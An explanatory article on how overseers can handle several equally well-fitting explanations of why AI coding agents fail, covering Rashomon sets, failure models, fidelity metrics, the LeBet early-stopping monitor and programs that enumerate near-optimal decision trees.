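# When several explanations fit the same AI failure equally well: how overseers can test them and decide what to trust

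## What a failure explanation is and why there can be more than one

A failure explanation is an account of why an AI system fails at some tasks and succeeds at others. Several explanations often fit the same record. Suppose a company uses an AI system to repair its software, and its record shows that 80 of 200 repair jobs failed. One short rule for predicting the failures is that the system fails when a repair changes more than 50 lines of code. Another is that it fails when it has to read more than ten files first. Long repairs tend to need a lot of reading, so the two rules mostly flag the same jobs, and each correctly predicts the outcome of 170 of the 200. But they suggest different fixes. If length is the problem, the company should split large repairs into small ones. If reading is the problem, splitting may achieve little, and the company should instead spend on better tools for finding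 and summarizing code.

Pairs of rules like this occur whenever the features that make a task hard tend to appear together. The company still has to do something about its system, usually before anyone knows which rule identifies the actual cause.

The figures are invented, but researchers do disagree over these two explanations. Deng and colleagues attributed the low scores of coding systems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from software repositories, to the amount of code the systems had to edit. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, looked at published runs of six models on a related test, SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.159 with the number of lines edited and −0.200 with the number of times the system opened or analysed code, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and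 0 is none. Both correlations are weak, and they differ little. Tasks that human developers rate as harder also tend to need more of both activities, so it is hard to tell from these runs which explanation is right.

### Agents, overseers and failure models

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. A coding agent might open a file, run a search and use the results to choose its next action. An agent built on a language model includes both the model and its *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results. The harness can greatly affect how well the agent performs. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, ran the same models in different harnesses on 242 coding tasks and found that one model's success rate varied by up to 8.4 percentage points. An explanation of an agent's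 failures therefore applies to one pairing of model and harness, and may no longer hold if either changes.

An *overseer* is a person or body that must judge an agent's failures and decide what to do about them, whether that is the team that built the agent or a regulator who has never seen its code. A *failure* is any result that fails the overseer's test, such as a repair that does not pass the software's own checks.

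A *surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates a complicated system, so that people can reason with the simple one instead. Decision trees, rule lists and short linear formulas are the usual choices, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). A *failure model* is a surrogate that predicts only whether the agent will fail at a task, not what the agent does along the way. Both of the company's rules are failure models.

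*Fidelity* is how well a surrogate's predictions match what the agent did on a stated set of cases. Each of the company's rules has a fidelity of 85% on the 200 recorded jobs, and that figure applies only to those jobs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, showed that a surrogate can more easily be both simple and faithful when it covers a narrower range of cases, so a rule with high fidelity on small repairs in one programming language may be useless elsewhere.

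Some surrogate methods require the simple model to match the original on every possible input. A failure model usually cannot meet that standard, because agents are not consistent. Lu and colleagues ran each task three times, and in 22.8% of task-agent pairs the three runs did not all end the same way. A rule that makes one prediction per task must get at least one of the three runs wrong in each of those pairs, which is about 7.6% of all runs even if it makes no other errors.

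*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) uses "fidelity" in a second sense, to mean closeness to the true relationships between features and outcomes. An overseer with two rules that fit the record equally well does not know those relationships, and so cannot tell from the record which rule has higher fidelity in this sense.

### Three questions about a failure

People who ask why an agent failed may want to know what kind of task it tends to fail on, which step caused a particular run to fail, or what inside the network produced the behaviour. Answering each of these questions requires different evidence.

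A failure model describes patterns that show up only over many runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), for example, draws on 9,374 recorded runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Because nearly every agent attempted every task, the researchers could compare successes and failures on a single task, which keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the result. Studies with only one to three agents could not do this.

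*Failure attribution* is the search for the step that caused a particular run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as a mistaken action that, if corrected, would make the run succeed. A run can contain several such errors, in which case the paper attributes the failure to the earliest.

Questions about the inside of a network concern its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Activations at some layer may predict the refusals without causing them. Changing the activations and checking whether the refusals change gives better evidence, but it still does not rule out other mechanisms.

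Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. The company's reading rule might hold over hundreds of jobs, while last Tuesday's failure came from a mistyped file name. An engineer who corrects the file name fixes that run but learns little about how the next hundred will go.

### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The idea that many models can fit equally well is older than AI agents. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. Breiman was criticizing statisticians' habit of fitting a model, checking that it fits, and then concluding that it describes how nature produced the data. Rudin (2025) restates his argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writing that if many different models fit, the statistician cannot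 tell which of them generated the data.

In Breiman's simplest case, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of the resulting equations generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible ones. No variable appears in all three, so anyone who wanted to know what drives the outcome would get a different answer from each.

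Decision trees and neural networks behave the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data, he could get quite a different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network on simple data 100 times, from different random starting points, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

The essay also recounts, for another purpose, how a judge interpreted a readable model. In the late 1970s Breiman grew a decision tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it to a meeting of the state's judges. One branch split off District N, where cases took longer. On the way out Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree didn't show why cases took longer there, so the judge supplied a reason. Because trees change so easily, a slightly different sample of cases might have produced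 one with no branch for District N.

### The Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a definition. They gather all the near-best models in a chosen class and call the collection a *Rashomon set*. In a lightly shortened form of the notation in Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, it is

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

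F is the class of models the analyst will consider, such as all decision trees with at most four leaves. Each model f in that class has an error, or loss, L(f). The model with the lowest error is f*. The *tolerance* ε is how far apart two models' errors can be while the models still count as equally good. The set contains every model in F whose error is at most ε above that of f*.

Suppose the best small tree for the company's record gets 28 of the 200 jobs wrong, an error of 0.14. A rule with one threshold is a tree with two leaves, so the length rule and the reading rule, which each get 30 jobs wrong, can be compared with it. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.15, or 30 wrong predictions, and both rules are in the set. If ε is 0.005, the limit is 29 and neither is. Somebody has to choose ε, but choosing between values this close would be hard to defend here, since chance alone would typically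 shift a count of 30 errors in 200 jobs by about five in either direction.

For this reason, Fisher and colleagues distinguish two versions of the set. The first contains the models that would be near-best on average over all the cases the process could produce, and the second contains the models that are near-best on the data in hand. An overseer can compute only the second and has to treat it as an estimate of the first. Computing it for a large class of models takes special algorithms.

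The members of a Rashomon set can conflict in more than one way. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject. Most attention has gone to *predictive multiplicity*, where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case, and to *explanation multiplicity*, where they give different reasons even if their predictions agree. A repair that changes 100 lines in a single file is a *disputed case* for the company, because the length rule predicts failure and the reading rule predicts success. For a repair that changes 100 lines and involves 20 files, both rules predict failure and only the reasons differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses "explanation multiplicity" more narrowly, only for the variation that appears when an analyst reruns one explanation method on one query.

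Ganesh and colleagues trace the effect to two losses of information. The recorded features leave out part of the world, and the sample is finite. More data helps with the second loss. On five public datasets, Poiret and colleagues found that explanations from different good models varied a great deal below 128 examples and converged as the sample grew. Collecting more runs can therefore help an overseer, but it won't always be enough. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) tested explanation methods on simulated data with known relationships. Of the data's characteristics, correlation between features did the most to make the explanations inaccurate. If long repairs nearly always involve heavy reading, another 200 jobs from the same source will show the same correlation.

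### Many agents for one task, or many descriptions of one agent

Most published findings on the Rashomon effect concern many equally good models for one task. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) applied the idea to agents. They trained several neural networks on the same expert demonstrations with different random seeds, then used formal verification to find those that behaved identically in the environment. Some of these networks still differed in which inputs they relied on most. Different explanations of the same behaviour can therefore each be correct, because each describes a different network. But the network in use is only one of many that training could have produced. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), training again could produce a model that is just as valid but organized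 quite differently inside.

An overseer usually has one existing agent and many equally faithful descriptions of it. A well-studied example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Outsiders cannot read its formula, but they can study its scores. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the news organization ProPublica found that race was important in an approximation to COMPAS and mistakenly assumed that it was important to COMPAS itself.

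Fisher and colleagues were more cautious. They took a class of models that predict the COMPAS score relatively well and calculated the least and the most that any of them relies on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-fitting model relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders cannot check directly. Rudin and colleagues still describe COMPAS's dependence on race as unclear.

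Language models raise the same difficulty. *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models* (2024) describes in ordinary language how GPT-3 might be reasoning and tries to turn that description into a surrogate model. The description allows many different structures, and the two that were built performed differently.

The formula for the Rashomon set also applies to descriptions of a fixed agent, with F as a class of failure models and L(f) as the share of the agent's runs that f predicts wrongly. When several predictive models are equally accurate, a popular remedy is to adopt the simplest or the fairest. A bank with ten such lending models can do this, and its choice changes what happens to its customers. The remedy doesn't carry over to descriptions of an agent, because picking the most convenient one doesn't change the agent. Unlike the bank, though, the overseer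 can often run the agent again on new tasks and check every rival description against the same system.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*, when the evidence available at a given time may be insufficient to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2009) gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can tell that the person didn't buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Some writers go further and hold that all evidence necessarily underdetermines any theory. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, dismisses this as little more than speculation that rests on a poor account of induction. The overseer has a problem whoever is right, because long repairs and heavy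 reading happened to occur together in the company's record, so it can't be used to distinguish between the two rules.

To get further, the overseer needs either more assumptions or new evidence. An assumption removes candidates from F. For example, if the engineers are sure that the agent handles long edits by running a script, they can drop the length rule, but their conclusion is then only as well supported as their belief about the script. An explanation is *identifiable* when the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whether that happens depends on the system, the questions the analyst puts to it, and which explanations count as admissible.

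New evidence can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will never tell them apart, but a magnet will. Balepur and colleagues built a test of this kind for coding agents. The agent must move the logic that two pieces of code share into a common parent while preserving every difference between them. As the code grew, the agent had more to understand but the edits stayed small, and accuracy fell sharply. This shows that having a lot of code to understand can make agents fail even when the edit is short, which the correlations from SWE-bench could not establish. It is still unknown how many failures on real repositories have that cause.

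## Building a readable model of where an agent fails

To turn a record of runs into a rule such as "the agent fails when a repair changes more than 50 lines", an overseer has to define failure, collect successful and failed runs, choose features and a class of models, fit a model, and check it on runs left out of the fitting. Each step makes some explanations easier to find than others, and the steps before fitting rule some out.

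### Defining failure and collecting runs

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They distinguish functional faults, where the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, where its total reward falls below a threshold. A driverless car that ignores a stop sign commits a functional fault, and one that arrives an hour late commits a reward fault. Reducing one kind of fault can increase the other, since a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner. Stopping at signs might therefore predict failure in a model fitted to late arrivals, but it would predict safety in one fitted to unsafe driving.

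When an agent attempts each task several times, anyone modelling its failures must also decide what counts as solving a task. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 coding tasks that one agent had attempted 4.8 times each on average. The agent solved 67.5% of the tasks at least once, but only 61.7% in at least half of its attempts. A task solved in one of five attempts counts as a success only by the first measure. The choice mattered little here, because the same three features ranked highest under both measures.

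Sometimes the test is at fault. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autopilot that fails to climb when the test points the plane's nose downward. The paper calls such failures spurious because the test breaks an assumption behind the requirement. If an overseer leaves them in the record, the resulting model of the agent's failures will partly describe bad tests.

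When failures are rare, researchers have to search for them. Zolfagharian and colleagues found failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising runs, and took an equal number of successes from random runs. But because the two groups came from different sources, a model could tell them apart partly by traits the search favours. Jodat and colleagues started from random tests and then generated many more, using fast approximations of the system to avoid running every test. From the initial tests alone, they could have found only two of their seven rules for one system, and none of the 47 rules they later confirmed for another.

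### Choosing the features

A failure model can only use the features it is given. Al-Haque and Johnson listed 63, covering the reference solution, the software repository and the wording of the task. Before fitting, they removed nine that were largely predictable from the others, a standard precaution because a model divides credit between closely related features more or less arbitrarily. The nine included the total number of lines changed and the number of files changed, but not the number of lines deleted. Their model could therefore link failure to deletions but not to the total size of the edit. In the software company's case, the same precaution might remove either length or reading, which would hide the dispute without settling it.

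A well-chosen addition can also reveal something new. One system that Jodat and colleagues tested divides a network's capacity among eight classes of traffic. Besides the traffic in each class, they tried every sum of two or more classes, 247 in all. One sum led to a rule that call quality fails when classes 5, 6 and 7 together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. An engineer with more than 25 years of experience said he could not have formulated that rule himself, and the source code does give those three classes priority over the others.

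The features also have to be understandable to people. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) compared two descriptions of coding tasks. One was an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text and that nobody can read directly. The other was a set of 15 ratings, such as how much specialized knowledge the task needs. The ratings predicted success slightly better than the embedding on three of four benchmarks and slightly worse on the fourth, so using readable features sacrificed little accuracy.

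*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 such scales for language models that answer questions. One of them, volume, measures how much work a task contains. Ten easy additions in one exercise are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they require no better arithmetic. Without a scale for volume, the extra failures might be counted as evidence of weak arithmetic. The same risk applies to long coding tasks.

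### Choosing between trees and rules

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, and each path through it is a rule. Zolfagharian and colleagues fitted trees to the failures of agents on two standard practice problems. In Cart-Pole the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Mountain Car it drives an underpowered car up a hill. Each question in the trees was whether a run passed through a particular "abstract state", a group of situations in which the agent expects similar rewards from each action.

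For Cart-Pole, the median *precision* (the share of predicted failures that were real) was 98.75%, and the median *recall* (the share of real failures that the tree predicted) was 98.9%. For Mountain Car, the figures were 96.25% and 93%. One Cart-Pole rule predicts failure when a run includes states 12 and 23 but not state 5. To interpret the rule, the researchers had to look up the positions and angles behind each state. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right edge of the track and the pole leans sharply to the right, so the agent has to push right, which takes the cart off the track. In state 5, the agent still has room to recover.

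Jodat and colleagues instead chose decision rules, which are separate if-then statements. They argue that rule learners produce fewer and shorter rules, whereas a tree may repeat the same group of questions on several branches. When they used trees with the settings of an earlier tree-based method, they got 40% more rules and 10% more conditions than with rule learners. Across 16 test subjects, their rule models averaged 83% accuracy, 72% precision and 88% recall. Zolfagharian and colleagues used different systems and data, so these figures do not show that rules are less accurate than trees.

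The argument for using rules is that people can read them, but being short doesn't make a rule more likely to be true. If an agent fails only when four conditions coincide, a model limited to two conditions per rule will return a simpler rule that is somewhat wrong. Even a rule that fits perfectly can fail to explain why the agent fails. Jodat and colleagues extracted 56 rules for an autopilot, and every test that matched one of these rules failed. The aircraft's handbook showed that 47 of the rules described impossible requests. The researchers could not tell whether the other nine described impossible requests or real faults in the autopilot.

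### LeBet: rules that stop a run early

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, describe LeBet, a method that learns readable rules from finished runs and uses them to stop new runs that look likely to fail. They tested it on a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B, which attempted all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software. They used 180 of the runs to learn the rules and the other 120 to test the method.

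The monitor is built from *predicates*, which are yes/no statements about the run so far, such as "at least eight repeated failed actions occurred in the last 50 steps". A language model proposed candidates. The researchers then varied the thresholds and time windows and added the negation of each predicate, for a total of 5,356 predicates. A rule joins one or more predicates with AND. The monitor joins the rules with OR, so it fires at any step where at least one rule holds. LeBet allows up to eight rules, each with up to eight predicates.

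Successful runs also contain errors and repetitions, so a single firing of the monitor is weak evidence of failure. LeBet instead looks at the share of steps so far on which the monitor has fired, starting from step 50. It searches for a set of rules that keeps this share low throughout successful runs and high throughout failed ones, and it scores each set by the gap between the two, ignoring up to 10% of the successes and 60% of the failures. The chosen monitor's share stayed at or below 0.68 in 31 of the 34 successful training runs and at or above 0.88 in 59 of the 146 failed ones, which gives a score of 0.20.

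The 60% allowance means the monitor only has to describe the failures that are easiest to tell apart from successes. This is a sensible way to save money, but an overseer should not read the rules as a general account of why the agent fails.

During a new run, LeBet keeps a running total of evidence, E, which starts at 1 and changes at every step:

E_t = E_{t−1} × exp(λX_t) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ))

X_t is 1 if the monitor fires at step t and 0 otherwise. The reference level p is 0.78, halfway between 0.68 and 0.88, and λ, about 0.328, sets how strongly each step counts. The formula works like a series of bets that the monitor will fire, at odds that would be fair if it fired on 78% of steps. Each step where the monitor fires multiplies the evidence by about 1.065, and each step where it doesn't multiplies it by about 0.768, so one step without a firing cancels about four with one. LeBet stops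 the run if the evidence is at least 100 at any step from 50 to 500. If the monitor fires at every step, the evidence reaches 100 at step 73.

The learned monitor has seven rules and ten predicates. It fires when any of these holds:

1. At least eight repeated failed actions occurred in the last 50 steps.
2. The agent's text matched a pattern for difficulty on eight consecutive steps, ending eight steps ago.
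3. At least two repeated failed actions occurred in the last five steps.
4. More than two tool errors occurred in a five-step window ending eight steps ago, or that window does not exist yet.
5. The agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps ago.
6. Fewer than 32 repeated failed actions have occurred up to two steps ago, and fewer than two repeated actions occurred in the first 50 steps.
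7. At least two tool errors occurred in the first 20 steps, at most two test commands failed in the last 16 steps, and fewer than eight failed in the first 50.

Some of these rules are plausible signs of trouble, but others are odd. Rule 4 holds for the first 12 steps of every run because the window is not yet complete. Rule 6 holds when the agent has *not* been repeating itself much, which doesn't seem like a reason for failure. The rules are easy to read, but they don't show why they work.

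On the 120 test runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. It saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of a run. The share of successes among the runs allowed to finish, which Chen and colleagues call output precision, rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. This share rose because the monitor stopped proportionally more failures than successes, even though the number of successes fell from 22 to 19. With only 22 successes to test on, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The rate measured on the training runs was 2.94%.

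Two of the stopped runs show that the monitor can fail to distinguish a run that would fail from one that would succeed. In one, the agent kept trying to replace text that was not in the file, and the run would have failed. In the other, the agent had already changed the default file permissions as the task required, and the run would have succeeded. The monitor fired on every step of both runs, so LeBet had identical evidence for both and stopped each at step 73.

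LeBet returns a single monitor. When two sets of rules have the same gap, it keeps the one with fewer predicates, then the one with fewer rules, and then the one it found first. Such ties are easy to produce because the gap depends on just two numbers, so any change to the rules that affects neither number leaves the gap the same. An overseer who sees only the returned monitor doesn't learn how many others did as well. Finding that out would take a search designed to collect them all.

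Chen and colleagues also prove limits on how often LeBet will wrongly stop a run or miss a failure. The proof assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that the monitor's firing shares stay stable when some training runs are swapped for others, but it doesn't require the rules to stay the same. An overseer could therefore have good reason to rely on LeBet to stop runs, but much less reason to trust its rules as an explanation.

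### Predicting success from the task alone

Other researchers use only the task to predict whether a coding agent will succeed, so they cannot mistake an agent's behavior on a hard task for the cause of the difficulty. They usually report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that their model gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

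Al-Haque and Johnson's model predicted with an AUC of 0.863 whether the agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, would ever solve a task. The model adds up the outputs of 400 decision trees, which nobody can read as a whole. A simple weighted sum of the features reached only 0.750. To interpret the larger model, Al-Haque and Johnson used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. The most important features were the number of lines deleted in the reference solution, the number of separate blocks of edits, and the average gap between those blocks. They conclude that scattered edits and large repositories make tasks hard.

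The two halves of that conclusion are hard to separate. Features of the solution alone gave an AUC of 0.846, features of the repository alone gave 0.839, and both together gave 0.861. A researcher who had recorded only solution features would have blamed scattered edits, and one who had recorded only repository features would have blamed repository size and layout, with nearly the same AUC to support either explanation.

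Al-Haque and Johnson held out a random 20% of the tasks for testing, but the tasks come from only 1,553 repositories, so most repositories probably contributed to both the training and test sets. A model could then do well partly by recognizing particular repositories, without learning anything about size that carries over to new ones. Holding out whole repositories would test for this.

Ge and colleagues ran a stricter check of this sort. Their model estimates an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task, and predicts success from the difference. When the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, predictions based on ratings of the held-out tasks had AUCs of 0.743 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.778 for GSO, a test of making programs faster. When they held out the whole benchmark, the AUCs fell to 0.696 and 0.743. Some of what the model learns about difficulty is evidently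 specific to one benchmark.

They also tested which sources of information mattered most, and the answer depended on the benchmark and on how they measured it. On SWE-bench Verified, adding information about the test cases raised the AUC by 0.036 when the model did not yet have the reference solution. Removing the same information from the full model lowered the AUC by only 0.008, because the solution made up for most of the loss. Both figures correctly measure how much the test cases matter. On GSO, the reference solution helped most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, the model predicted nearly as well from the problem statement alone as from all the sources together.

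The studies seem to disagree about how well the problem statement predicts failure. Al-Haque and Johnson found that its wording predicted little, with an AUC of 0.599, while Ge and colleagues reached 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified using the statement alone. Part of the difference arises because Ge and colleagues included many agents, and knowing each agent's average success rate was already enough to reach 0.718. They also had a language model rate things like how much debugging the problem would need, whereas Al-Haque and Johnson counted things like pronouns per sentence. The low score therefore shows that grammar is a poor guide to difficulty, but not how much the content of the statement matters.

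### Measuring fidelity when failures are rare or common

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, says little when nearly all runs end the same way. If an agent fails on 20 of 1,000 jobs, a model that always predicts success is 98% accurate and explains nothing. When failures are common, always predicting failure looks just as good. The counts reported for LeBet give a real example, if each stopped run counts as a predicted failure and each unstopped run as a predicted success:

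| Measure on the 120 test runs | Stop every run | LeBet's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 40.0% |
| Precision | 81.7% | 90.6% |
| Recall | 100% | 29.6% |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 13.6% |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.14 |

Stopping every run gets the highest accuracy and F1 score, although it would lose every success. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that ignores correctly predicted successes. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four combinations of prediction and outcome. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that makes the same prediction every time. LeBet's coefficient of 0.14 is low, mainly because the monitor lets most failures continue.

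Al-Haque and Johnson's results show the same problem when success is the common outcome. Always predicting success earned an F1 score of 0.806, higher than the 0.741 of their weighted sum. Matthews correlation ranks the two correctly, with 0 for always predicting success and 0.341 for the weighted sum.

Precision also depends on how common failures are, so a figure measured on balanced data may not hold in use. Zolfagharian and colleagues fitted their Cart-Pole trees to equal numbers of failures and successes, but they expect failures to be much rarer in real agents. If only one run in 100 failed and a tree's error rates stayed the same, its precision would drop from almost 99% to about 44%. Its AUC would not change, because AUC does not depend on how common failures are. AUC is therefore useful for comparing models on the same data, but an overseer can't use it to work out how many alarms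 will be false.

To judge a failure model, an overseer needs at least its precision and recall for failures, measured on held-out runs at the failure rate expected in use, and the same scores for a model that always gives the same answer. The Matthews correlation or the AUC can summarize performance in one number. If the model gives probabilities, the overseer also needs to check that they match how often tasks fail. For example, about 30% of the tasks with a predicted 30% chance of failure should fail.

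The choice of measure can decide which explanation wins. Suppose the company's length rule misses 20 of the 80 failures and raises 10 false alarms, while the reading rule misses 10 and raises 20. Both are right on 170 of 200 jobs, but the length rule has higher precision (86% against 78%) and the reading rule has higher recall (88% against 75%). Without knowing any more about the cause, a company that mainly wants to avoid false alarms would keep the length rule and split up its large repairs, while one that mainly wants to catch failures would keep the reading rule and buy search tools.

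## Finding the other explanations that fit equally well

The record below is hypothetical. For each of 400 runs of a coding agent, an overseer noted whether the repair was long and whether it changed more than one file.

| Kind of repair | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Long and multi-file | 150 | 120 |
| Long only | 6 | 3 |
| Multi-file only | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 238 | 24 |

Four rules fit this record equally well:

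- the agent fails if the repair is long;
- the agent fails if the repair is multi-file;
- the agent fails if the repair is both;
- the agent fails if the repair is either.

Each of the four rules is right on exactly 340 runs, or 85%. All four correctly predict 120 failures among the repairs that are both long and multi-file, and 214 successes among those that are neither. They differ only on the 12 repairs that are long or multi-file but not both. Three of the six long-only repairs failed, and so did three of the six multi-file-only repairs, so a rule gets three right in each group whether it predicts success or failure for that group.

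Those 12 runs are only 3% of the record, but runs like them could become more common if the agent's work changes. Suppose the next 100 repairs are all to an old program written as one enormous file, so every repair is long and single-file. The "long" and "either" rules predict that all 100 will fail, while the "multi-file" and "both" rules predict that none will. The record has only six repairs of this kind. Three of them failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

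With two yes/no features, an overseer can check every possible rule by hand, because there are only 16 ways to assign predictions to the four kinds of repair. The four rules above tie for best, and the next best gets only 250 runs right, so any tolerance below 22.5 percentage points gives the same Rashomon set. Checking by hand is impossible for records with many more features. With 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees that ask up to four questions in a row, according to *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). Finding the good ones requires a program that can rule out most of the others without checking each one.

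### Listing every good decision tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list a complete Rashomon set of small decision trees for real data. It gives each tree a score, where lower is better:

score = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an endpoint where the tree makes its prediction, and λ is a penalty that favours small trees. The set contains every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score, so ε here is a fraction of the best score, not a fixed amount of error.

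The penalty can remove rules that fit as well as the best one. With λ at 0.02, the length rule, which has two leaves, scores 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. The "both" rule needs three leaves and scores 0.21. If ε is 3%, the limit is 0.196, and "both" and "either" drop out even though they make no more errors than the length rule. They return when ε reaches about 10.6%. An overseer who wants every equally accurate rule should use a small penalty or a tolerance wide enough to allow a few extra leaves.

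TreeFARMS builds trees one question at a time. For each unfinished tree, it works out the lowest score the tree could still reach if its unfinished branches made no errors. If that score is over the limit, TreeFARMS discards the tree and everything that could grow from it. Suppose an unfinished tree splits the runs by whether the repair is long and predicts success for all the long ones. It is already wrong on 123 of the 400 runs, so its score will be at least 0.35, which is over the limit, whatever questions are added about the short repairs.

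This test is more precise when it accounts for runs with identical features but different outcomes, because a tree must make the same prediction for all of them. Of the 150 long, multi-file repairs, 120 failed and 30 succeeded, so a tree that uses only these two features must get at least 30 wrong. Adding the smaller of the two outcome counts for each of the four kinds of repair gives 30 + 3 + 3 + 24 = 60, so no such tree can make fewer than 60 errors.

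The resulting set can still be enormous. On a dataset of defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a 15% tolerance gave about 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS stores each shared branch only once, and it can draw random samples when the whole set does not fit in memory.

The user must also set TreeFARMS's tolerance in advance, and a poor guess may produce billions of trees or hardly any. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) avoids the guess with a program, SORTeD, that lists trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point. SORTeD can do this because a tree's score is the sum of its two branches' scores. In the paper's example, the best left branch and the best right branch each score 0.10, so the best tree scores 0.20. The next tree must replace one branch with its runner-up. Replacing the right branch gives 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42,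 and replacing the left gives 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. SORTeD outputs the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other for later.

A short list may be enough for some purposes. Arslan and colleagues compared the five most important features in the best 100 trees with those in the best 10,000, and found a close match on 26 of 29 datasets. The single best tree matched closely on 19. The full ranking of features was less stable, with a close match on 17 datasets for the best 100 trees and on five for the best tree alone. But a list of fixed size can miss a rival explanation. If the best 100 trees all attribute the failure to length and differ only in whether "long" means 48, 50 or 53 lines, a tree that attributes it to the number of files may rank 101st.

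Heile and colleagues describe PRAXIS, a program that searches faster but isn't guaranteed to find every tree within the limit. For each question that could come next in a tree, PRAXIS completes the tree using a fast method that gives good but not always optimal results, and drops the question if the completed tree is over the limit. When it finds a better branch on one side of a question, it allows more errors on the other side and searches there again. Every tree it returns is within the limit.

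The table shows the time and peak memory each program needed for trees up to five questions deep, with λ at 0.02 and ε at 3%. A program that needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB did not finish.

| Dataset | Records | Yes/no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.3 GB |
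| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 12.5 s, 2.9 GB | 365 s, 3.3 GB | 1.2 s, 0.9 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.28 GB |

In their own tests, Arslan and colleagues found that SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used up to ten times less memory. In the comparison above, SORTeD finished on 22 of the 24 datasets and TreeFARMS on only four, but TreeFARMS was faster on three of those four. For a few thousand runs and a few dozen features, either may be adequate. With hundreds of features, PRAXIS is probably the only practical choice.

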